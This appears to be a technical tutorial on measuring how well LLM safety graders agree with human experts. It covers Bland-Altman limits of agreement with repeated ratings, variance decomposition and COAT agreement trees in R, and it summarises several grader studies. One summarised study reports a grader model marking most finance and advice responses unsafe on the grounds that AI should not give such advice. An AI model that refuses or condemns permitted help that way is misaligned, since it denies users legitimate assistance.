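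The study used the simple formula to compare each grader's overall score with the mean of the two reviewers' scores. The resulting limits of agreement are correct for that comparison, but they are too narrow for anyone who wants to replace one reviewer with a grader, because averaging two reviewers' scores halves the variance that comes from a single reviewer.

Calculating the correct limits for one reviewer requires the within-abstract variance of the human scores, which the article does not report. But the reported variance puts an upper bound on how wide the limits can be. It already includes half of a single reviewer's variance, so adding the other half can at most double it. The correct limits are therefore at most √2, or about 1.41, times as wide as those calculated from the reported variance.

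| Grader | Bias | Reported limits, against the mean of two reviewers | Widest limits against one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.24 | −0.99 to +1.47 | −1.5 to +2.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | +0.42 | −0.94 to +1.78 | −1.5 to +2.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | −0.02 | −1.13 to +1.08 | −1.6 to +1.5 |

The true figures are between the last two columns, apart from sampling error. They probably differ appreciably from the reported limits, because the reviewers agreed poorly. The study measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between abstracts. For the mean of two reviewers, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across the criteria.

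Liu and colleagues reasonably call the biases of all three graders acceptable or negligible, but the spread matters more here. Even the reported limits for ChatGPT reach almost a point and a half on a scale that is only four points from end to end. The overall score averages seven criteria, so the limits for a single criterion would probably be wider.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Repeated ratings also let the company divide its variance of 2.28 into parts. It already has the within-item variances of the grader and the experts. To find the item-by-method variance, it subtracts the noise that remains in the averages:

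1.20 − 0.10/5 − 1.50/3 = 1.20 − 0.02 − 0.50 = 0.68

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-method variance | 0.68 | 30% |
| Grader noise between runs | 0.10 | 4% |
| Disagreement between experts | 1.50 | 66% |
| Total | 2.28 | 100% |

Using the mean of five runs would narrow the limits only from ±2.96 to ±2.91 around the bias. About two thirds of the variance comes from experts giving different scores to the same answer, so clearer criteria or joint training for the experts would probably narrow the limits more.

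The item-by-method variance comes from how the grader judges particular answers. Its square root is 0.82, so if the true gaps follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between −2.0 and +1.2. On some answers the grader is lenient by two points, and running it more times or asking more experts won't change that. If those answers share a feature, such as language or topic, a regression tree may be able to find it.

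These estimates are less reliable than the total, since each is calculated from other estimates that have their own errors. The estimate of the item-by-method variance can even be negative when the true variance is small and the experts' ratings are noisy. A negative estimate is a sign that the study can't distinguish the variance from zero.

### Comparing the grader with a second expert

The company's grader failed, but another expert might have failed too. Bland and Altman pointed out in 1986 that even a perfect new method will not agree with an old one that gives variable results. A perfect grader, with no bias, noise or item-by-method variance, would still have limits of ±1.96√1.50, or ±2.40, against a single expert. These limits are wider than the acceptable difference of 2, so no grader could pass this test with these experts.

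The company should therefore work out how well two experts agree. The difference between two experts' scores for the same answer contains the noise of both, so its variance is 2 × 1.50 = 3.00. The average difference is zero because the choice of which expert's score to subtract is arbitrary. The limits are ±1.96√3.00, or ±3.39.

The grader's limits extend 2.96 on either side of its bias, so its scores vary less around an expert's than a second expert's would. Even with the bias of −0.40, both limits are within the experts' range. If the company currently relies on whichever expert is available, replacing that person with the grader would not make single scores less consistent with another expert's. The replacement still might not be a good idea, because the experts' range is wider than the company said it could accept.

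This comparison can make a poor grader look good. Ignoring bias, a grader agrees with an expert better than a second expert does whenever its noise variance and item-by-method variance add up to less than the experts' within-item variance. Here they add up to 0.78, compared with 1.50. A useless grader that gives every answer the same score has no noise, and its item-by-method variance is the variance of the answers' true severity. If that were 1.00, the differences between this grader and an expert would have a variance of 1.00 + 1.50 = 2.50 and limits of ±3.10, so it would still appear to agree with the expert better than a second expert does.

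This can happen when the experts disagree a lot and the answers are similar in severity. The company can guard against it by comparing the grader with a constant score on the same answers. It should also look at the item-by-method variance directly, because a second expert's errors are partly random, whereas the grader repeats its errors on the same kind of answer.

If the company instead compared one grader run with the mean of three experts, the variance would be 0.68 + 0.10 + 1.50/3 = 1.28 and the limits would be the bias ± 2.22. The matching baseline is a fourth expert compared with the mean of the other three, which has a variance of 1.50 + 1.50/3 = 2.00 and limits of ±2.77.

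### How precise the limits are

If the company had collected one grader score and one expert score for each of its 100 answers, with the same variance of 2.28, the standard error of each limit would be about √(3s²/n) = √(3 × 2.28/100) = 0.26. The 95% confidence interval for each limit would extend about half a point in either direction.

That formula doesn't suit repeated ratings. Averaging makes the bias more precise, and the variance is now a sum of parts that the company has estimated from different amounts of data. Zou (2013), in *Confidence interval estimation for the Bland-Altman limits of agreement with multiple observations*, gives methods for both unpaired and paired replicates, and they work even if the number of ratings varies between items. For unpaired ratings, the calculation has three steps:

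1. Find a confidence interval for the variance of the item mean differences and for each within-item variance, using the chi-square distribution.
2. Combine them into an interval for the total variance. The distances from each estimate to the end of its interval are squared, added and square-rooted, after multiplying each within-item variance by its correction factor.
3. Combine that with the interval for the bias in the same way.

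For the company, this gives an interval of −3.72 to −3.05 for the lower limit and 2.25 to 2.92 for the upper limit. Both intervals lie entirely outside the acceptable difference of 2 points, so sampling error does not explain the grader's failure. Each interval extends further outwards from the estimated limit than inwards because a sample is more likely to miss a large variance than to show one that isn't there.

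For the heart data, MedCalc gives an upper limit of 2.77, with a confidence interval from 2.05 to 4.12 by Zou's method. The interval is this wide because there are only 12 patients. The four calculations in that example differ by far less than the width of the interval.

The main problem with pooling is that it makes this interval too narrow. If the company entered its 1,500 pairs into the simple formula, it would get a standard error of 0.07 and an interval extending only 0.13 either way. That is less than half the correct distance, because 1,500 pairs from 100 answers contain far less information than 1,500 separate answers would.

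For a fixed number of expert ratings, rating more answers gives slightly more precise overall limits than rating each answer more often. Three hundred answers with one expert each would give a standard error of 0.15, compared with about 0.17 for the company's 100 answers with three experts each. However, the repeated ratings let the company break down the variance.

Precision will matter more once the company divides its answers into groups. A subgroup of 25 answers with the same variances would have confidence intervals about twice as wide as those for all 100.

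## Growing a tree that splits on bias and spread

The company's grader failed overall, but it may still be reliable on some kinds of answer. COAT searches for those kinds using the covariates that the company recorded, which are language, topic and length. It works in six steps:

1. Turn each item's scores into two numbers, one for the bias and one for the spread.
2. Test whether the two numbers are related to each covariate. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a relationship at least that strong arising by chance.
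3. Correct the p-values for the number of covariates.
4. Choose the covariate with the smallest corrected p-value, as long as it is below a set level, normally 0.05. If none is, stop.
5. Find the cut on that covariate that best separates the items, and divide them there.
6. Repeat all this within each group until no covariate passes the test or the groups are too small to divide.

*Tree Models for Assessing Covariate-Dependent Method Agreement* (Karapetyan, Zeileis and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure for one rating per method. Extending it to repeated ratings changes only the first step.

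### Turning each item into two numbers

With single ratings, the first number is the item's difference, yᵢ, and its average over all the items is the bias. The second is the squared distance of that difference from the mean difference, (yᵢ − d̄)², and its average is the variance. A covariate related to the first number is therefore related to the bias, and one related to the second is usually related to the spread.

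Repeated ratings need a second number that also includes the noise within each item. If every item has the same number of ratings, these are the pairs:

| Ratings | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Single | yᵢ | (yᵢ − d̄)² |
| Unpaired replicates | ȳᵢ | (ȳᵢ − d̄)² + (1 − 1/m_G) s²_Gᵢ + (1 − 1/m_E) s²_Eᵢ |
| Paired replicates | ȳᵢ | (ȳᵢ − d̄)² + (1 − 1/m) s²ᵢ |

Here ȳᵢ is the item's mean difference, s²_Gᵢ and s²_Eᵢ are the variances of the grader's and the experts' scores for that item, and s²ᵢ is the variance of its m paired differences.

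The averages match the formulas in the previous section, except that an average divides by n and the usual variance divides by n − 1. For unpaired replicates, the average of the second number is the variance of the item means plus the two correction terms. For paired replicates, W is the average of s²ᵢ and B is m times the variance of the item means, so W + (B − W)/m simplifies to the variance of the item means plus (1 − 1/m)W, which is also the average of the second number. When the number of pairs varies between items, the match is less close because Bland and Altman's bias gives more weight to items with more pairs.

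The company's data are unpaired. One of its answers had a grader mean of 4.2 and an expert mean of 5.0, with variances of 0.20 and 1.00. The overall bias is −0.40, so the two numbers for this answer are

first: 4.2 − 5.0 = −0.8

second: (−0.8 + 0.4)² + (4/5 × 0.20) + (2/3 × 1.00) = 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.67 = 0.99

Over all 100 answers, the first number averages −0.40 and the second averages 2.27, almost exactly the variance of 2.28 that the company calculated earlier.

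Two thirds of this answer's second number, the spread, comes from experts disagreeing with each other. A tree built on these numbers can therefore split off a topic on which experts disagree unusually often, even if the grader does no worse there. After any split on spread, it helps to break down the variance within each subgroup to see which part has changed.

### Testing one covariate

Call the two numbers aᵢ and bᵢ, and suppose the covariate x is numeric, such as length. The test starts by multiplying each item's numbers by its value of x and adding up the results:

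t = (Σxᵢaᵢ, Σxᵢbᵢ)

The linear statistic consists of two sums. The first will be unusually high if long answers tend to have large differences, and the second will be unusually high if long answers tend to have widely scattered differences.

To judge what counts as unusual, the test imagines shuffling the values of x among the items. If length has nothing to do with agreement, every shuffle is as likely as the real arrangement. (This holds only if the items are independent of one another, which safety prompts often are not.) Nobody has to carry out the shuffles, because formulas give their average and their covariance matrix:

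μ = (n x̄ ā, n x̄ b̄)

C = n/(n − 1) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × V

V is a two-by-two matrix that holds the variances of a and b and the covariance between them, all calculated with a divisor of n. The last step combines the two sums into a single figure, called the quadratic form:

c = (t − μ) C⁻¹ (t − μ)ᵀ

If the covariate is unrelated to agreement and the sample is large, c approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, one for the bias and one for the spread. A value above 5.99 gives a p-value below 0.05.

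If a and b are uncorrelated, c equals (n − 1)(r_a² + r_b²), where r_a and r_b are the covariate's correlations with a and b. An ordinary tree that compares only averages uses r_a but not r_b.

For a categorical covariate, such as topic, the test adds up a and b separately within each category. With K categories there are 2(K − 1) degrees of freedom, so five topics give 8, and c has to exceed 15.5 instead of 5.99. Recording topic in thirty fine categories makes it hard for the test to detect anything.

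### The test worked by hand

Eight invented items, in two groups of four, are enough to follow the arithmetic.

| Group | Differences | Squared distances from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | −3, 3, −2, 2 | 9, 9, 4, 4 |

The bias, or mean difference, is 0 in both groups, but the differences are much more scattered in group 1. The covariate x is the group number.

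1. Because x is 0 for the first group, only group 1 contributes to the sums. Its differences add up to 0 and its squared distances to 26, so t = (0, 26).
2. Over all eight items, the differences average 0 and the squared distances average 28/8 = 3.5. Four items have x = 1, so the expected sums are μ = (0, 14).
3. The variance is 3.5 for the differences and 12.25 for the squared distances, and the covariance between them is 0. Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² is 2. Multiplying each variance by 2 and by 8/7 gives 8 and 28, which are the variances of the two sums.
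4. The statistic is c = 0²/8 + 12²/28 = 144/28 = 5.14.

With 2 degrees of freedom, the joint test's p-value is about 0.08. A test of the spread alone has the same statistic but 1 degree of freedom, so its p-value is about 0.02. The joint test is weaker here because it also tests for a difference in bias, and there isn't one. A test of the bias alone has a statistic of 0 and a p-value of 1, so an ordinary tree would not separate these groups.

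Eight items are far too few for a real analysis, and the chi-square approximation, which gives a p-value of 0.08, is poor with so little data. There are 70 ways to divide eight items into two groups of four. Only the observed division and the same division with the groups swapped give a joint statistic as large as 5.14, so the exact p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

### Choosing the covariate and the cut

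Testing many covariates makes false alarms more likely. If none of them had anything to do with agreement and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 14% with three covariates and 46% with twelve. COAT by default applies a Bonferroni correction, which in its simplest form multiplies each p-value by the number of covariates. Suppose the company's tests give these results:

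| Covariate | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Topic | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Length | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The tree splits on language. Topic would have passed if tested alone, but it fails after the correction. It may pass at a later step, once the tree has separated the languages.

COAT chooses the covariate first and then the cut, whereas early tree methods compared every cut on every covariate at once. *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning* (Schlosser, Hothorn and Zeileis, 2019) explains that the older approach favours covariates with many possible cuts. If all 100 answers have different lengths, there are 99 places to cut on length but only one way to separate two languages, so a cut on length is more likely to look useful by chance. COAT removes that advantage by giving each covariate a single p-value.

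COAT calculates the same statistic c for each possible division into two groups and chooses the cut with the largest value. If each side must have at least 10 answers, the company would have 81 possible cuts on length. For categories, COAT considers every way of sorting them into two sets, so five topics give 15 possible cuts.

To illustrate the search, suppose the eight items listed above are 100, 200 and so on up to 800 words long, in that order, and each side of the split must have at least two items.

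| Cut | Items on each side | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 words | 2 and 6 | 1.88 |
| Over 300 words | 3 and 5 | 3.57 |
| Over 400 words | 4 and 4 | 5.14 |
| Over 500 words | 5 and 3 | 2.81 |
| Over 600 words | 6 and 2 | 0.05 |

The best cut is at 400 words. Its statistic of 5.14 can't be converted to a p-value in the usual way, because it is the largest of five. The p-value for length comes from the earlier test, which uses the lengths themselves. That test gives a statistic of 2.64 and a p-value of 0.27, so COAT would not have searched for a cut on length.

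After a split, the process repeats within each group. If length mattered only for Portuguese answers, the company might end up with three subgroups: English, short Portuguese and long Portuguese. The tree stops growing when no covariate passes the test. Some other methods grow a large tree and then remove the branches that don't help prediction.

A tree that tests covariates one at a time can miss the effect of a combination. For example, a grader might be a point too lenient on long English and short Portuguese answers, and a point too harsh on short English and long Portuguese ones. If the four kinds of answer are equally common and the differences vary equally within each, neither language nor length is related to the differences on its own, so the tree will probably never make the first split. A team that suspects such a combination can record it as a separate covariate.

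### Three versions of the tree

The procedure above is the conditional inference version of COAT. It is called "conditional" because it treats the observed scores as fixed and is based only on the ways they could have been shuffled. Karapetyan and colleagues compared it with two alternatives.

| Version | Model of the differences | Test of a covariate | Choice of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional inference | None; uses yᵢ and (yᵢ − d̄)² directly | Shuffling test | Largest two-group statistic |
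| Distributional | Normal distribution | Shuffling test on the model's scores | Largest gap in scores between the groups |
| Model-based | Normal distribution | Whether running totals of the model's scores drift | Best fit of a separate model to each group |

The scores in this table are not ratings. In a fitted statistical model, an item's score measures how strongly that item pulls each parameter up or down. For a normal distribution, the two scores are

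(yᵢ − d̄)/σ² and [(yᵢ − d̄)² − σ²]/σ³

where σ is the fitted standard deviation. These are the same two numbers that the conditional inference version uses, shifted and rescaled by constants. Shifting and rescaling do not affect the quadratic form, so the two versions give the same test. Karapetyan and colleagues prove this for numeric covariates and say that a similar proof works for categories. One consequence is that the conditional inference test does not depend on the differences being normal, although the limits of agreement that come out of it still do.

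The model-based version instead orders the items by the covariate, for example from shortest to longest, and keeps a running total of the scores. If agreement doesn't depend on length, the total fluctuates around zero. If the grader is lenient only on long answers, the total moves steadily away from zero until the length where agreement changes, then returns. For a numeric covariate, the test compares the largest departure from zero over all possible cuts with a threshold that accounts for searching over those cuts.

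This matters when agreement changes abruptly. In the eight-item example, the scatter jumps at 400 words, but the default test measures how well agreement follows a straight-line trend in length, so its statistic was only 2.64. The model-based test would use the best cut instead. Schlosser and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data sets of 250 observations, using trees that fit regression lines. The model-based test picked the right covariate more often when the true cut was far from the middle, at the 90th percentile, while conditional inference did better when the change was gradual.

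They also tested the GUIDE method, which in its usual form uses only the residuals, the gaps between the observations and the fitted line. It could not detect a change in the line's slope that did not change the average, just as an ordinary tree cannot detect a change in spread. Using the full set of model scores substantially reduced the problem.

The default COAT test can also miss patterns that rise and then fall, or the reverse. If a grader is equally lenient on very short and very long answers but accurate on medium ones, the correlation between its bias and answer length may be close to zero. A team that thinks this is plausible can replace the word count with a categorical variable that groups length into three or four bands.

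Conditional inference is the sensible default. Karapetyan and colleagues do not recommend the model-based version for COAT in its present form, because its false-alarm rate strayed from the intended 5% in their simulations. Running it as well can still be useful for finding an abrupt change that the default missed, if the team treats the result as a lead to check on new data.

### Testing two groups chosen in advance

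A team that already knows which groups it wants to compare doesn't need to search for them. If the company suspected from the start that its grader was worse in Portuguese, it could use the two-sample Bland-Altman test, which is the COAT test applied to a single covariate with two categories. The null hypothesis is that both groups have the same bias and the same variance of the differences.

The test gives one p-value for bias and spread together, one for bias alone and one for spread alone. Karapetyan and colleagues note that these are not corrected for multiple testing, and suggest starting with the joint test before moving on to the separate ones. In their example, they tested whether agreement between two activity monitors, which estimate how much energy a person uses in a day, differed between men and women. The p-values were 0.649 for the joint test, 0.619 for bias and 0.366 for spread.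 With only 48 people, this is weak evidence that the monitors agree equally well for both sexes.

Because the groups are fixed beforehand, the result can confirm or contradict a hypothesis. A subgroup that a tree finds is only exploratory, since the same data are used to find and test it.

The spread-only test can be misleading if the groups differ in bias. In the R package for COAT, the source file *R/utils.R* calculates squared distances from the mean of the whole sample, not from each group's own mean. Suppose a sample has 80 English answers with a bias of +0.10 and 20 Portuguese answers with a bias of −0.90, and the standard deviation is 0.50 in both languages. The overall mean is −0.10. The average squared distance from it is about 0.29 for English and 0.89 for Portuguese, so the spread appears to be about three times as large in Portuguese even though it is the same.

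The false difference disappears if the groups are the same size, because both means are then equally far from the overall mean. The joint test is still valid as a test of whether agreement differs at all. To check whether the spread differs, a team can compare the standard deviations within the groups, or subtract each group's bias from its differences before running the spread-only test.

### Reading a published tree

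On the web page for their 2023 paper, Karapetyan and colleagues apply COAT to two kinds of kidney scan in 111 patients. Both estimate relative kidney function as a percentage of the total. The reference method is a static scan with the tracer DMSA, and the other is a dynamic scan with the tracer DTPA. Each difference is the DTPA estimate minus the DMSA estimate. The covariates are age and sex.

The tree has one split, at age 35.

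| Subgroup | Bias | Standard deviation | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 or under | −0.49 | 3.42 | −7.2 to +6.2 |
| Over 35 | +0.25 | 7.04 | −13.5 to +14.0 |

On average, the DTPA scan gives nearly the same result as the DMSA scan, whatever the patient's age. But for an individual patient over 35, the two can differ by about 14 percentage points in either direction, twice as much as for a younger patient. If doctors could accept a difference of 10 points, they could use either scan for younger patients but not for older ones. The tree did not split on sex.

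The tree split on age because of the difference in spread. An ordinary tree would almost certainly not have made that split, because the biases differ by only 0.74 points. With these standard deviations and 111 patients, the standard error of that difference is at least 0.99, however the patients are divided between the two age groups.

Age may not be the real explanation, however. When Karapetyan and colleagues also allowed splits on the mean of the two measurements, the tree split on that mean twice and never on age.

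A tree can also split mainly on bias. In another comparison of activity monitors, Karapetyan and colleagues used the model-based version and found a split at age 41 (p = 0.023). The bias was −385 kilocalories a day overall, −536 for people aged 41 or under, and −207 for older people. The limits of agreement were narrower in both subgroups than in the whole sample.

### Running COAT in R

The software is a free package called coat for the statistical language R. Hapfelmeier, Karapetyan and Zeileis (2025), in *Conditional Method Agreement Trees (COAT)*, document its functions. If the company had one grader score and one expert score per answer, it could grow and draw a tree with three lines:

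```r
library(coat)
tree <- coat(grader + expert ~ language + topic + length, data = ratings)
plot(tree)
```

Despite the plus sign in the formula, the package subtracts the second score from the first, so this order gives grader minus expert. The plot command draws a separate Bland-Altman plot for each subgroup, and adding `tp_args = list(confint = TRUE)` to the command shows confidence intervals. To compare two groups chosen in advance, the company would use `batest(grader + expert ~ language, data = ratings)`.

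Each answer must have exactly one row. If the company entered all 1,500 pairs of scores as separate rows, the tests would find splits that aren't there.

These are the main settings:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `alpha` | 0.05 | The corrected p-value a covariate must beat |
| `minsize` | 10 | Smallest subgroup allowed |
| `minsplit` | 2.5 × `minsize` | Smallest group that the tree will try to split |
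| `maxdepth` | No limit | Greatest number of successive splits |
| `means` | FALSE | Whether the tree may also split on the mean of the two scores |
| `type` | "ctree" | Conditional inference; "mob" gives the model-based version |

The default minimum of 10 items per subgroup is low for a safety decision. If the differences are normal, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation is 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate with 10 items, so the true limits of agreement could be nearly twice as wide as they appear. With 25 items, the interval is 0.78 to 1.39 times the estimate. Raising `minsize` to 25 makes the subgroups more trustworthy, but the tree can no longer isolate a problem that affects only 15 answers.

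Setting `alpha` to 1 makes the tree split whether or not the difference is significant. This is a reasonable way to explore the data as long as `maxdepth` keeps the tree small and nobody reports the subgroups as findings.

According to the source file *R/coat.R*, the package by default drops any row with a missing value, including a missing covariate. Adding a covariate that the company recorded for only half of its answers would therefore halve the sample. The package prints a message if the sample was too small to run any test. If a tree has no splits and that message did not appear, no covariate passed the test. The package also treats weights as counts by default, so an answer with a weight of 10 counts as ten answers. Using such weights to correct for over-sampling risky topics is unsafe because they make the evidence look stronger than it is.

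The version of the package that most users will install handles only single ratings. In late August 2026, CRAN, the main archive for R packages, still listed version 0.2.2 of Hapfelmeier, Karapetyan and Zeileis's *coat* (2025), dated July 2025, rather than version 0.3.0, which handles replicates. The change log on R-universe (2025), another package archive, lists no support for repeated ratings in any version up to 0.2.2. That version would accept each answer's average grader score and average expert score without an error, but the limits of agreement would be too narrow.

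Until the new version arrives, a team can calculate the two numbers for each answer itself and give them to the tree program that coat relies on. That program is part of the R package partykit, documented in *A Toolkit for Recursive Partytioning* (2026). If the columns `gap` and `spread` hold the two numbers, the command is:

```r
library(partykit)
tree <- ctree(gap + spread ~ language + topic + length, data = items,
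              control = ctree_control(minbucket = 10, minsplit = 25))
```

This runs the same joint test on the two numbers as COAT does. The `spread` column measures squared distances from the overall bias even after the tree has split, whereas Karapetyan and colleagues' formula uses the mean of the group being tested. The joint test is unaffected, because changing the centre only adds a constant and a multiple of `gap` to `spread`. But the average `spread` in each subgroup does change, so the team should not read a subgroup's variance directly from the tree. It should recalculate each subgroup's bias and limits from the original ratings, using the formula for unpaired replicates.

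## Choosing the covariates the tree may split on

The tree can find a weakness in the grader only if the team has recorded a covariate related to it. But each extra covariate makes the effects of the others harder to detect, and some covariates produce splits even when nothing is wrong with the grader. The company has recorded language, topic and length. Studies of other graders give some idea of whether these are good choices and which others might be worth adding.

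### What an extra covariate costs

Each added covariate makes a real difference harder to detect, because the tree corrects for multiple tests. With three covariates, a p-value has to be below about 0.017 to produce a split, and with twelve it has to be below about 0.004. Suppose the company's grader is 0.7 points more lenient in one of two equally common languages, and the item mean differences within each language have a standard deviation of 1.1. With 100 answers, the joint test would detect this roughly 80% of the time if language were the only covariate, 65% of the time with three covariates, and 45% of the time with twelve.

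It therefore makes sense to leave out near-duplicates, such as a character count alongside a word count. A covariate that hardly varies is no use either, such as the source model when all the company's answers come from one chatbot.

If the company wants people to score some kinds of answer and the grader to score the rest, it also needs covariates that are known before anyone grades a new answer. Language and length meet this condition, and so does topic, as long as the company labels new answers the same way as those in the study. The amount by which three experts disagreed about an answer does not, because it is known only after all three have graded it. Such covariates can still help a team understand the disagreement or rewrite the criteria, but they belong in a separate exploratory tree.

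### Where graders disagree with each other

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) covers harm category, criterion, language and style in one study. The National Research Council of Canada carried it out on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Six models graded GPT-4o-mini's responses to 356 prompts, answering yes or no on six criteria. Of the prompts, 300 asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned more obvious harms, such as violence and crime. The study had no human ratings, so it measured only how well the graders agreed with each other.

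These are the results in English, on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect):

| Criterion | Decisions and advice | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

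For responses about decisions and advice, pairs of graders gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time, which was no better than chance because most verdicts were "safe". Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all.

Language and style mattered too. For violence and crime, alpha on the safety question was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu. The researchers also rewrote each advice response in ten ways, such as more formally or more cautiously, while trying to preserve its content. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts in only 78% of comparisons between these versions. In one case, it called a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings but called the English original safe, although the original lacked them too.

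If two graders give opposite verdicts on a response, at least one of them must disagree with any given expert. That is a good reason to include harm category and language among the covariates the tree may split on. But the study can't show which grader is wrong or by how much, and six graders that agree could all be wrong.

The criterion needs different treatment from the other covariates because it describes the question, not the response. A team that scores each response on six criteria should grow six trees, one for each criterion, because a response can have only one row in each tree.

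### Where graders disagree with clinicians

The difference between criteria also appears when researchers compare graders with people. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that talk to simulated patients, book appointments and request prescriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and the study averaged the two models' scores. Eight clinicians then rated a sample of 75 conversations without seeing those scores. Three rated the clinical dimensions and five the operational ones, and each conversation received two to four ratings per dimension.

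Higher scores mean better performance here, so a negative difference means that the graders were harsher than the clinicians.

| Dimension | Graders minus clinicians | Within one point of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | −0.95 | 79% |
| Workflow accuracy | −0.67 | 84% |
| Triage quality | −0.52 | 84% |
| Task completion | +0.22 | 88% |

The rate of agreement within one point seems respectable for safety, but it doesn't show that the graders score almost a full point lower than clinicians on average, on a scale that spans only four points. Vatanparvar and colleagues call this harshness desirable in healthcare because the graders are more likely to flag a problem than to miss one. That is reasonable for screening, but it lowers pass rates. A conversation passes if it scores at least 3, so one that clinicians would give 3.5 would typically get about 2.5 from the graders and fail.

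The sizes of these gaps are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The researchers chose conversations to cover the full range of scores and gave priority to the extremes. At that stage, the only scores they could have used were the graders' own, and selecting on a grader's scores distorts its apparent bias. They had also held three practice rounds in which they compared the clinicians' ratings with the graders', which may have made the two sets of ratings more similar. They don't report the spread of the differences, so readers can't calculate limits of agreement from the published figures.

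The same study shows why a characteristic can affect the scores without affecting the disagreement between graders and clinicians. GPT-5.5's average triage score varied by 0.79 points depending on the simulated patient's personality, which may well be because the agent did worse with patients who said little. The study did not compare graders and clinicians by personality, so this variation is not evidence that the graders were wrong about any type of patient.

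Missing information is another candidate covariate. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. Raters judged whether each reply acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail, instead of answering as if nothing were missing. The same four models graded all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians, O and G, rated 50 of them without seeing the models' grades or knowing which model had replied. Afrasyab, also a physician, was a third rater.

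Some deletions removed nothing important, so Afrasyab sorted the prompts by what was left. The table shows the share of replies that each clinician judged appropriate and the average share across the graders.

| Kind of item | Items | Graders | Clinician O | Clinician G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Clinical question, needed information missing | 28 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
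| Rewriting or administrative task | 8 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The graders were more lenient than both clinicians overall. Compared with clinician O, they were 0.33 more lenient where needed information was missing and 0.09 stricter on rewriting and administrative tasks. The gap with clinician G was similar for the two types of task, at 0.11 and 0.04 respectively. So missing information looks like a strong covariate if the company wants to match clinician O, but a weak one for matching clinician G. Even the contrast for clinician O is uncertain, because there were only eight administrative items.

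Agreement between graders can also be misleading. Across the 200 replies, the four graders were unanimous on 88% of those where the prompt left the answer undetermined, but on only 56% of those for rewriting and administrative tasks. They agreed with each other most on the kind of item where they differed most from the clinicians. When all four called a reply appropriate, clinician O still disagreed about one time in four. A team that chose its covariates by looking for disagreement among graders would have missed whether the prompt left the answer undetermined.

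Whether the grader and the chatbot come from the same provider may also matter. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three graders approved 70% of them on average. Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient grader overall, but Afrasyab still found a gap of about 0.11 after allowing for this. Across all four models, the link between sharing a provider and getting a better verdict had a p-value of 0.04, the smallest the test could produce with four graders and four chatbots. However, this result compares graders only with each other, so it doesn't show that clinicians would have agreed with the other three. Each provider also had only one model in the study, so a grader might just favour its own style. This covariate is worth considering when items come from several chatbots, because a team can easily record which chatbots share the grader's provider.

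Information can also be missing from the response. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could spot medical answers that left out something important. On 540 answers that clinicians had checked for omissions, the models did little better than guessing. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, a model had a 49% to 56% chance of ranking them correctly, depending on the model and the scoring criteria. Across this and a second dataset, when models and clinicians both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. The three models are well behind today's best, so current models may do better.

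Omissions are a plausible cause of disagreement, but a team can't use them to route new answers, because it takes an expert to identify what an answer omits. The team can more easily record in advance whether the prompt lacks necessary details. Someone who hasn't seen any scores should apply that label.

### The average score as a covariate

If a grader is accurate on mild responses but lenient on severe ones, and no recorded characteristic captures severity well, a team can turn on the coat package's `means` setting. The tree can then split on the mean of the two scores.

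The choice of covariates can have a large effect on the tree. Karapetyan and colleagues compared a finger cuff with a catheter in 51 patients to measure how much blood the heart pumps. The tree could split on the mean measurement, age, sex, weight and several other characteristics. It split only once, on the mean at 6.5 litres a minute, and agreement was better below that point.

Such a split may reflect a real problem with one method at high values, but unequal noise can produce the same pattern. Let A be the grader's score and B the expert's. Then

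Cov(A − B, (A + B)/2) = ½[Var A + Cov(A, B) − Cov(B, A) − Var B] = (Var A − Var B)/2

The two middle terms cancel, so the difference is correlated with the mean whenever one set of scores has a larger variance than the other. Random error adds to the variance, and single expert ratings often contain more random error than a grader's scores.

A grader that reports the true severity of every response can still look lenient on severe responses and harsh on mild ones when its difference from an expert is compared with the mean of their two scores. For example, if true severity has a variance of 1 and one expert rates each response with random error that also has a variance of 1, the variance is 1 for the grader's scores and 2 for the expert's. The covariance between the difference (grader minus expert) and the mean is then (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. The mean has a variance of 1.25, so the difference falls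 by 0.5/1.25 = 0.40 points for each one-point increase in the mean.

A tree would very probably split on the mean. Its correlation with the difference is −0.45, which with 100 items gives a test statistic of about 20, above the threshold of 5.99 for a single covariate. Averaging three experts per response flattens the slope to −0.15, but the statistic is still about 8.

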